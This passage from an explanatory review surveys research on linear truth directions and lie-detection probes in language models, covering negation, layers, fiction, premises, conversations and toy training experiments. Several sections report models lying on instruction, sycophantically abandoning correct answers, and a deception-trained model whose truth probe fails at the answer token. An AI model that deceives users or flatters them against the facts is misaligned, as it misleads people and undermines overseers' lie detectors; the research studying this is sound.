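In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction. They modelled the activation of a statement roughly as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P separates them one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

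We can work out from this when a probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, the difference between the average true and false activations is 2(t_G + t_P), so that is the direction the probe will find. Among negated statements the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). How well the probe separates negated statements therefore depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones, which would explain accuracy below 50%.

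The remedy is to fit the probe on affirmative and negated statements together. As *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, researchers find one direction that best predicts truth across the mixture and another that separates affirmative from negated statements. They then train a small classifier on each activation's positions along these two directions. In Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, this method classified 94% of simple statements correctly. It also detected 95% of lies in more realistic conversations, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The same pair of directions appeared in the base version of Llama-3-8B, so it does not depend on post-training. In *Social Priors*, a general direction fitted on affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations had an AUROC of 1.0 on each kind in Qwen3-32B.

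A reader asked Bürger whether t_G is a feature the model uses or only a mixture of narrower features that happened to work on the test statements. He replied that he couldn't rule out a mixture, because nobody can test every kind of statement, but noted that the direction worked on topics and sentence types that weren't in its training data.

If Bürger and colleagues are right, the probes failed on negation because researchers fitted them on too narrow a set of statements. The failure does not show that the model lacks a general truth direction, let alone that nothing in it tracks truth.

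### Differences between layers and models

In April 2026, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the relative strength of the two directions changes across a model's layers. They fitted a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only affirmative statements about cities. From the fourth layer, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

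The lengths of the directions explain this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 0.33. After that, t_G became dominant and t_P's share shrank. Marks and Tegmark found the same sequence earlier in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were first opposed, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger's two directions are a stage in the model's processing.

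On this evidence, the direction found by a probe in an early layer tracks something like association between words rather than truth. We can infer little about later layers from this failure. But all of Poulis and colleagues' models had been through post-training, so we cannot conclude from them that a text-only model would make the same transition.

The transition may also depend on how capable the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann saw reversed results in the last layers of their older model, where Llama-3.1-8B has no such problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight models and counted a transfer to negated statements as successful if the AUROC exceeded 0.5:

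| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency came from the weaker models and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. They are probably right about Llama-2-7B, where true and false statements on most topics were hard to separate cleanly at any layer. But they used only one layer for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and the formula predicts near-chance transfer. A deeper layer might have given six out of six. The threshold of 0.5 is also low, since an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success.

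Their most useful control tested whether a probe could construct a truth direction from any sufficiently large list of numbers. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's parameters with random ones and fitted new probes on statements about animals. The new probes had an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements, compared with 1.0 for probes fitted with the trained parameters, so the information those probes used came from training on text.

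### Counting and arithmetic

Truth directions are less reliable when the model has to reason about a statement. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". With two cities, a model can check each one separately without counting, and a probe fitted on simple statements about cities still did well. Transfer began to fail with lists of three and was close to chance with lists of five. Even a probe fitted on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on lists of five reached 0.82.

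The score of 0.82 shows that the activations partly separated true from false counting statements, but along a different direction. This counts against a single truth direction, at least one that a linear probe can find at the end of a statement, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to track the truth about the cities.

Probes did poorly, however, on sums with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even when they were fitted on such sums. Their AUROC was 0.59 with a prompt that asked whether the sum was correct. The model may not have calculated the answer by the time it reached the full stop. If so, it had formed no judgement of the sum for a probe to find, and the failure doesn't show that it fails to represent the truth of other statements.

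When Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the best direction became nearly perpendicular to the one found without it. Yet with the question, probes fitted on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities. For sums with one operation, the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0. One explanation is that a model does more to assess a statement when the assessment will help it predict what comes next. If so, fitting a probe on statements without a question may underestimate what the model can distinguish.

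These experiments have some limitations. The counting statements were longer as well as harder, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that the models might store the truth of harder statements in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or at a token other than the last.

### Unfamiliar wording

A truth direction should give the same result for two sentences that mean the same thing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by adding spelling mistakes and stray punctuation to statements, translating them into French and Spanish, and putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p of its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Predictable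 text has low perplexity.

New probes were fitted to each altered version of the statements, so failures could not be due to a probe having learned from normal sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on simple statements was at least 0.96 before any changes and fell as perplexity rose. It also fell in the other models, and just as steeply on exam questions that the model could answer correctly. Translation was an exception, because it made true and false statements harder to separate without making them noticeably less predictable.

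This failure is more direct evidence against tracking truth than the earlier ones, because changing the order of the words doesn't change whether Paris is in France. The models seem to separate true from false partly by how closely a sentence resembles familiar text. But a model may be unable to identify the city in a badly misspelt sentence, which would leave it no clear claim to classify. Part of the drop may also come from the probes. Among the Llama-3.1 models, probe accuracy fell fastest in the largest one, whereas the models' own answers to "true or false?" became slightly more robust with size.

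Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results either. The researchers expected a model's knowledge of a subject to be more robust if its training text covered the subject well, but small changes badly hurt performance on history questions and had much less effect on sociology and marketing questions.

The new probes worked well on negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier negation failure was a problem with the trained probe, not with the model's representations. They are right in the sense that the activations contain the information. But the result doesn't show that one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements, because a probe fitted only on negated statements can use t_G − t_P.

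### Perpendicular directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Waïss Azizian and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. A probe trained on a mixture of tasks didn't work well on a new one, and combining the directions from the other tasks couldn't reproduce the new task's direction.

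*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports the same pattern in five models for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. It compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. No two tasks' directions had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B every cosine was between −0.10 and 0.10.

Perpendicular probes do not rule out a shared truth direction. Return to the earlier example, but suppose that each activation has three numbers and that truth always affects only the first. In statements about geography, an irrelevant feature f adds 3f to the first number and f to the second. In statements about biology, another irrelevant feature g adds 3g to the first number and g to the third. Logistic regression then finds these weights:

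| Training statements | Weights |
|---|---|
| Geography | (1, −3, 0) |
| Biology | (1, 0, −3) |
| Both | (1, −3, −3) |

The cosine similarity between the first two directions is only 0.1, and each probe does badly on the other subject because it doesn't cancel out that subject's irrelevant feature. The third probe works on both subjects but would fail on a new subject with its own irrelevant feature. So a model could have one truth direction and still produce results much like those of Azizian and colleagues.

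The example also suggests that training on more kinds of statement should help if the irrelevant features repeat from one subject to another. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that increasing the variety of the training data improved performance considerably, while increasing the amount mattered less. Variety did not help in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. The reason is unclear, but the two studies may have been looking for different things. A probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is correct can succeed by detecting confidence, which may be represented differently in a maths problem and a quiz question.

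The perpendicular directions are therefore evidence that researchers can't find a single truth direction in one task and use it in all the others. They are weak evidence that the model has no shared direction, and hardly any evidence that it doesn't track truth, since it could track truth in a separate way for each task.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Whether separate directions matter depends on what we want a truth direction for. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed that a state inside a model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

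Truth directions do best on accuracy, which requires a state to be mostly right about matters where we would expect the model to be right. The best probes are almost perfect on simple factual statements. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that the state be reasonable given the model's training text, since someone could train a model on deliberately misleading text. They preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would explain why models perform so well. But a direction that followed corpus consensus would also meet the accuracy requirement, since it would be wrong only on rare statements like the one about Uranus.

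Truth directions only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for coherence. They want a state to respect logic, to cover sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", and to stay the same when only the wording changes. In the middle layers of capable models, truth directions generally handle "not". Bao and colleagues' probes also transferred from single statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on half the topics. Truth directions do worst with rewording, as the results for misspelt and rearranged statements showed.

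Uniformity requires the same state, read in the same way, to work across subjects. Transfer from numbers to Spanish words is impressive, but transfer to counting is poor, and the directions for different question-answering tasks have little in common. Tests on fiction and sycophantic answers are also relevant. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity, and later results have strengthened it. But they regard this standard as partly practical. If researchers learned to predict where a model stores the truth of each kind of statement, they could read its states reliably without finding a single direction.

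The evidence that models use these representations is narrower. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper explains why use matters with the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe could likewise extract accurate verdicts that play no part in what the model does. Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that changing an activation along a truth direction changes the model's verdict on whether a translation is correct, but a belief should affect much more than that. If a model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, then making it represent the sentence as false should change its advice to someone going out in the rain, perhaps from taking an umbrella to taking a newspaper.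 Another reason for caution is that detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed (Cooney 2026, *Did you lie?*).

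## Fiction, sycophancy and false premises: what a truth direction responds to

Researchers usually look for truth directions with statements about ordinary facts, such as where a city is, in settings where nobody wants a false answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) added statements that are true because of a definition, a rule of logic, a story or a moral judgement, as well as answers that a model gave because a user wanted them. These additions help show what a direction responds to besides the facts.

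### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

| Kind | Example of a true statement | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | The meanings of the words |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" | How the world is |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" | The rules of inference |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | What happens in a story |
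| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", then "This is not wrong" | Common moral judgement |

A language model wrote all of these except the ethical ones, which came from an existing collection. It made the false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting a wrong detail, as in "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark". Each statement it wrote appeared as an assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

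In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes fitted on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics and noted its answers. They then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. If the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user, they counted the new answer as a lie. Each lie had a matching honest case, in which the same user stated the answer the model had originally given. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

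When a model defers to a physics professor, its belief may have changed, in which case its new answer is not a lie. The researchers reduced this risk by using only questions on which the model was initially more than 50% confident. The results were similar when they instead used only questions it had originally answered correctly.

The researchers call the other kind expectation-inverted lying. They used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. Because the user had asked for falsehoods, they counted the true statements as lies.

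Probes fitted on the five ordinary kinds reached only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, sycophantic and expectation-inverted. For sycophancy this is a clear failure, because a direction that tracked the facts should separate right answers from wrong ones whatever the user believes. For expectation-inverted lying, the labels reverse the facts, so a direction that tracked the facts would score 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. A score of 0.55 means that the request to be dishonest removed most of the usual separation between true and false statements.

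A probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of lying, so it had apparently learned partly to give false statements high scores and partly what the user expects. Its AUROC would have been 0 if it had learned only the first and 1 if it had learned only the second, since someone who asks for a fact expects a true statement.

A probe fitted on all the data together did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data miss it. But this probe ranks true statements above false ones in reply to "Please tell me a fact" and below them after the request to be dishonest, so its scores can't track factual truth in both cases. It also gives sycophantic answers low scores, so it doesn't simply track what the user wants to hear.

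In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe with the opposite labels, marking the correct answer as true even in examples that instructed the model to answer incorrectly. The probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when the same Llama model played characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The model's activations can evidently support both a probe for literal truth and a probe for the answer the situation calls for, and the training labels determine which one researchers find.

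Ordinary truth probes can end up tracking obedience instead of truth, because their training data don't separate the two. Von Klinski and colleagues told the model to put its answers in square brackets, then compared the correct answer to 7 + 6 in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". A probe fitted on true and false statements about cities and translations had an AUROC of 0.07, so it nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer higher. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on a test where the wrong answer was merely more probable than the right one. Obedience therefore explains the probe's errors better than text probability does.

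A probe's results also depend on where researchers read the activation. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements incorrectly. Its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, but probes could still predict its answer from the activation just before the answer. The researchers suggest that the model keeps the facts and that later layers reverse the answer. This is hard to check because, when a model reverses nearly every answer, a probe that predicts the answer also predicts the truth if its output is reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested a truth probe on a model that had been trained with rewards for deception. The probe had an AUROC of 0 at the last token before the answer but worked normally two tokens earlier. At the last token, it may have been reading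 what the model was about to say.

### Truth in fiction

Frodo never existed, so read literally, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is no truer than the same sentence with a wrong detail. A direction that tracked correspondence in this literal sense would score both about the same. But directions fitted on empirical statements rank statements that are true in a story above those that are false in it, as we would expect if they tracked coherence. Russell objected to coherence as an account of truth because a good novel can be coherent too.

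One reply is that when people talk about Frodo, they leave out the words "in the story". David Lewis made a well-known proposal of this kind in 1978. With those words restored, the sentence is about a real book by J. R. R. Tolkien, and it is true of the world. The prompt "Please tell me a fact" encourages this reading, because neither version would be a fact if read literally.

If the reply is right, the result is compatible with correspondence but is weak evidence for it. A text-only model has unusually good access to facts about stories, because Tolkien's text determines what Frodo did. The isolation objection is about facts that no text determines, such as where Paris is, so success with fiction can't answer it.

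Further tests could distinguish the two readings. One could use sentences that rule out an implied "in the story", such as "Frodo was a real person who carried the One Ring to Mordor". A direction that tracked correspondence should give this a low score and "In Tolkien's novel, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" a high one. Another test could use popular mistakes about stories. Sherlock Holmes never says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, though many people think he does. A direction that tracked the text of the stories would give the claim that he says it a low score, whereas one that tracked corpus consensus might give it a high score.

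It would also help to compare fictional statements with empirical ones, because an AUROC for fictional statements compares them only with one another. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" could score above its false counterpart but far below "The city of Paris is in France". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence on how the two kinds compare in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They fitted probes to accept real truths but not fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", then relabelled the fictional statements as "true" and refitted the probes.

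Across 21 models, the new probes rejected a median of less than 2% of the real truths about cities that the old probes had accepted, and less than 8% of those about word meanings. If the models had represented real and fictional truths in the same way, the new labels should have caused more of these rejections. But the probes may have relied on names, since "Bikini Bottom" is enough to show that a sentence is fictional.

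Models can also distinguish fiction from reality when asked. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, had models complete "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and similar prompts about other things. An ordinary model separated real things from well-known fictional ones. A truth direction could still not reflect this distinction, for example if it classed a statement about Hogwarts as true because the statement matches the novels.

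Stories that contradict the facts about a real subject are harder for a probe to handle. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play a Party member from George Orwell's *1984* and asked whether British law permits only one political party, which is true in the novel but not in reality. Their probe, which they had trained to follow reality, did well overall but consistently did worse on fictional characters than on conspiracy theorists or historical figures. Perhaps the activations represent both the fictional answer and the real one to some degree.

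### Why some probes transfer and others do not

Ying and colleagues found that they could use the directions alone to predict how well a probe would transfer, but only with the right measure of similarity. The ordinary cosine is unsuitable because it treats all dimensions equally. Llama-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but for these statements nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100, so two probes can have very different weights in the other dimensions without affecting their scores.

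Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and marks truth. The second has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is irrelevant. One probe has the weights (1, 10) and another has (1, −10). The two probes give almost the same score to every statement because the second number is so small. Yet their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, which suggests that they are nearly opposite.

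The remedy is to weight each dimension by how much it varies. For two directions a and b, and a matrix Σ that contains the variances and covariances of the activations in the test data, the weighted cosine is

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

In the example, this gives (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98, so the probes are nearly the same. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

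The high figure is less surprising given that aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test statements, which makes the weighted cosine the correlation between those scores. If one probe is nearly perfect on a dataset, another probe with strongly correlated scores will usually be good too. Calculating the measure also requires first fitting a probe on the test data, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

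Still, the measure shows that perpendicular directions are even weaker evidence against a shared notion of truth than they seemed. By the ordinary cosine, most pairs of directions in this study were nearly perpendicular, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. This doesn't explain away the results of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes were nearly perpendicular and also failed to transfer.

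Ying and colleagues tested whether the kinds of truth share the same directions. They removed everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind, then fitted new probes on the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own kind but transferred to only some of the rest. This suggests that the kinds of truth have overlapping sets of directions, most of which work for several kinds but not all. The researchers describe a spectrum from directions that work for every kind to directions that work for only one.

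The direction that works for everything, like Bürger's general direction, might be only a mixture of narrower ones. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest this to explain what happened when they tried to change a model's answers.

In that experiment, the researchers added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question they measured log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer), where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. The directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and a direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

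These effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours directions derived from factual statements. But the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the general direction to decide what is true. If use is one criterion for belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein proposed, the narrower directions are better candidates for representing what the model believes.

### What post-training changes

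Almost all of these results come from chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and satisfy users. Ying and colleagues also tested base models, which matter more for the isolation objection. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base version and 0.59 in the chat version.

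Post-training therefore seems to have moved the representations of sycophantic answers away from those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. In the Qwen models, however, the change appeared only when the researchers fitted their probes with a stronger penalty on large weights. We also don't know whether the change causes the sycophancy, since training that rewards agreement could produce both.

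The change does not extend to plain facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied probes fitted on the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version. These probes classified 95.8% of statements about cities correctly, against 95.9% for probes fitted on the tuned version itself. On Spanish translations, the base model's probes did better than the tuned model's own, with 88.8% correct against 84.1%. Studying an assistant is therefore a reasonable way to learn how its base model represents facts such as the location of Paris, but a poor way to learn how the base model represents an answer that a user is pressing for.

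The user's influence is also visible in the model's activations. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on reasoning models explained up to 74% of the variation in how probable the correct answer was relative to the user's wrong one. A truth direction can therefore miss sycophancy that a different probe could detect.

### Judging from premises

Text that comes before a statement can be evidence for or against it. If we learn that four children are playing in some water, we should become more confident that they are wet. A direction that responds to this premise is behaving as Bayes's theorem requires, so we shouldn't dismiss its response as mere coherence with the context. But the size of the response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A premise that is equally likely whether or not the statement is true should leave the direction's score unchanged.

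Stefan Schouten and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They fitted probes on statements without premises, then measured how the scores changed when premises came first. With school science questions and Llama-2-7B, one probe gave these average scores:

| What came before the statement | Statement the premises support | Statement the premises contradict |
|---|---|---|
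| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premises described as "correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| The same premises described as "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The scores moved the right way, so the direction does respond to evidence, but it also responded to text that contained none. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the score changed by about as much, on average, as it had with the real premises. Unrelated premises had nearly the same effect. This was partly due to the probe, because the changes were only about half as large, relative to the effect of real premises, when they fitted it on examples that included premises.

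The last row of the table shows what happens when a model is told that a true premise, that New York is in the northern hemisphere, is "incorrect". If the model fully accepted this claim, the premises should not have raised the supported statement's score. If it relied only on what it had learned about New York, the word "incorrect" should not have changed the score. The actual scores lie between these two outcomes. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of the OLMo model followed the claim more closely than the base version did, which fits the evidence that post-training makes models more likely to go along with what they are told.

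Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for the premises towards "false", without changing the words. The probe's scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for statements that followed from the premises, and rose for statements that conflicted with them. This is evidence that the direction helps the model make inferences from one sentence to another, which an experiment that only changes how a model classifies one sentence would not show.

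A model's answers can be even more sensitive to irrelevant context. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements about invented towns in the prompt and then asked about real cities such as Surat. The invented towns are not evidence about where real cities are, but the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before. Statements that are true in well-known stories had a smaller effect, of about 17%.

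### Conversations and characters

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a factuality direction through conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They began by telling the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, false answers to basic science questions scored higher on this direction than true ones.

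The researchers suspected that the direction followed whatever answer was appropriate, so they fitted a new one on data that included opposite-day examples labelled with their real truth values. The new direction worked on opposite day but still flipped in other conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Another system had written these conversations, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had taken part.

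By the end of the chakra conversation, false answers about chakras scored above true ones, and the model's own accuracy on those questions had fallen from 78% to 0%. The direction still separated true from false on basic science, where the model's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. The conversation about consciousness is harder to interpret because people disagree about the right answers.

Two results count against the idea that the direction follows coherence with the preceding text. After Gemma told a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its scores for related claims hardly changed, although the story contained plenty of text that those claims could cohere with. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking, while the text they shared only grew longer.

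Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the role the model is playing. This is a kind of coherence with a particular speaker's views rather than with the whole text. Similarly, CCS found Alice's opinions instead of the right answers.

Simply asserting a falsehood or assigning a role seems to have less effect. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in Qwen3-8B's prompt and translated its activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often than without the false facts, even when the model was processing an answer that treated those facts as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also reports little change in the truth representations of a 70-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to play a historical figure. In Gemma, the flips were weaker at 12 billion parameters and nearly absent at 4 billion, so size may explain Qwen's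 result but not the larger model's. A long conversation in which the model has already committed to a view may matter more than an instruction.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe after the user asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied, and fell when the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. We would expect the last two changes from a probe that tracked truth, but not the first, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't make it truer. Tran thinks the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support to this, but in four other models the pattern did not hold for questions outside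 the probe's training data.

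## Models trained from scratch on true and false text

Truth directions respond to roles, instructions and earlier conversation as well as to facts. It isn't obvious why a text-only model should have them at all, since training rewards it for predicting the next token, not for recognising that a sentence is false. Some researchers have looked for an explanation by training small models only on text they wrote themselves. Because they know which statements are true and how the false ones are arranged, they can check whether a model comes to treat true and false statements differently.

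### How recognising falsehood can help prediction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones. Suppose a writer claims that the moon landing was a hoax and continues "and that the Earth is". A model that represents the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability than it otherwise would, and so predict the text better.

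Ravfogel and colleagues built a minimal world in which this is the only advantage of recognising falsehood. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In a share ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In the rest, the researchers draw both attributes at random, which might give "France, Lima, Japan, Oslo".

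Consider a model that has memorised the right attribute for every subject and now has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over all N possible attributes. If it checks the first pair, it can do better. After "France, Paris" it can give "Tokyo" a probability near 1, and after "France, Lima" it can spread its probability evenly over all N. With N large enough that a random draw hardly ever hits the right attribute, the losses in bits are:

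| Type of example | Loss if the model ignores the first pair | Loss if it checks the first pair | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (share ρ) | −log₂ ρ | 0 | −log₂ ρ |
| False (share 1 − ρ) | log₂ N − log₂(1 − ρ) | log₂ N | −log₂(1 − ρ) |

Weighting the savings by how often each type occurs gives the average gain:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the model was about the hidden true-or-false bit. It is 1 bit when half the examples are true, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are. At 99%, about four fifths of the gain comes from the 1% of examples that are false. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores the first pair has a loss of 15.6 bits on a false example, compared with 9 bits for a model that checks it.

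### Matches that cancel

A single layer is enough to do the checking. In the simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, each subject adds a signal for its memorised attribute and subtracts a signal for itself. Each attribute does the reverse, subtracting a signal for itself and adding one for the subject it belongs to. The layer then averages these contributions:

| Text so far | From the subject | From the attribute | Total |
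|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France, Lima | Paris − France | Peru − Lima | Paris − France + Peru − Lima |

When the recalled attribute matches the observed one, everything cancels. A mismatch leaves four signals behind, which make the activation longer.

A linear probe can't detect this difference directly, because the leftover signals are different for every mismatch. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the model stopped here, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute. But language models normally rescale each activation to a standard length, which makes the difference detectable. Suppose every signal has strength 1. The activation at the attribute then contains the attribute, a marker for its position in the sequence, and half of the total in the table (the average over two tokens). Its length is √2 after a match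 and √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3 after a mismatch. Rescaling the activation to length 1 leaves the position marker at 1/√2 = 0.71 after a match and 1/√3 = 0.58 after a mismatch, so a probe can tell true from false from the marker's strength alone.

The same rescaling improves the prediction of the second attribute. After a match there is less clutter, so the signal for "Tokyo" is larger and the model becomes more confident. After a mismatch the signal is smaller, and the model spreads its probability more widely. To do this, the model only has to compare what it has memorised with what it reads, which doesn't require a concept of truth.

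### Memorising first, separating later

In a fuller version of the experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the examples true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. By then it was almost certain of the right attribute even in false examples, where this confidence led to a high loss. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and around the same time the model became less confident after a mismatch.

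The direction took longer to appear when false examples were rarer. It still appeared when only one example in a thousand was false, but not when all of them were true, except in a simplified model that had to attend equally to every token. With only true examples, the first pair carries no useful information, so a model that could vary its attention learned to ignore it.

So a model may have to be trained on some falsehoods to represent truth in this way. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) similarly found that models trained on more toxic text developed an internal representation of toxicity that was less entangled with other features. That study did not test truth, but it suggests that removing every falsehood from a corpus could make a model worse at detecting falsehood.

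Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on ordinary English sentences about a single relation, such as where people worked, always pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The same two phases appeared. They also tested Llama-3-8B, which had been trained on ordinary text. When asked about someone's language, it gave the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to its activations partly reversed the effect. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model might also continue a run of errors because it has learned to continue patterns.

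Evidence about the mechanism itself is less favourable. Ravfogel and colleagues took versions of Pythia-6.9B, a base model, saved at different points in training, and probed whether the statements leading up to a final one were true. By step 3,000, the model completed 24% of the final statements correctly and the probe's AUROC was 0.59. By the end of training, these figures were 88% and 0.83. The two rose together for much of training, without the sharp separation seen in the toy model. They also found no sign that rescaling created the truth signal, which built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, probably among several.

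### "True" as most frequent

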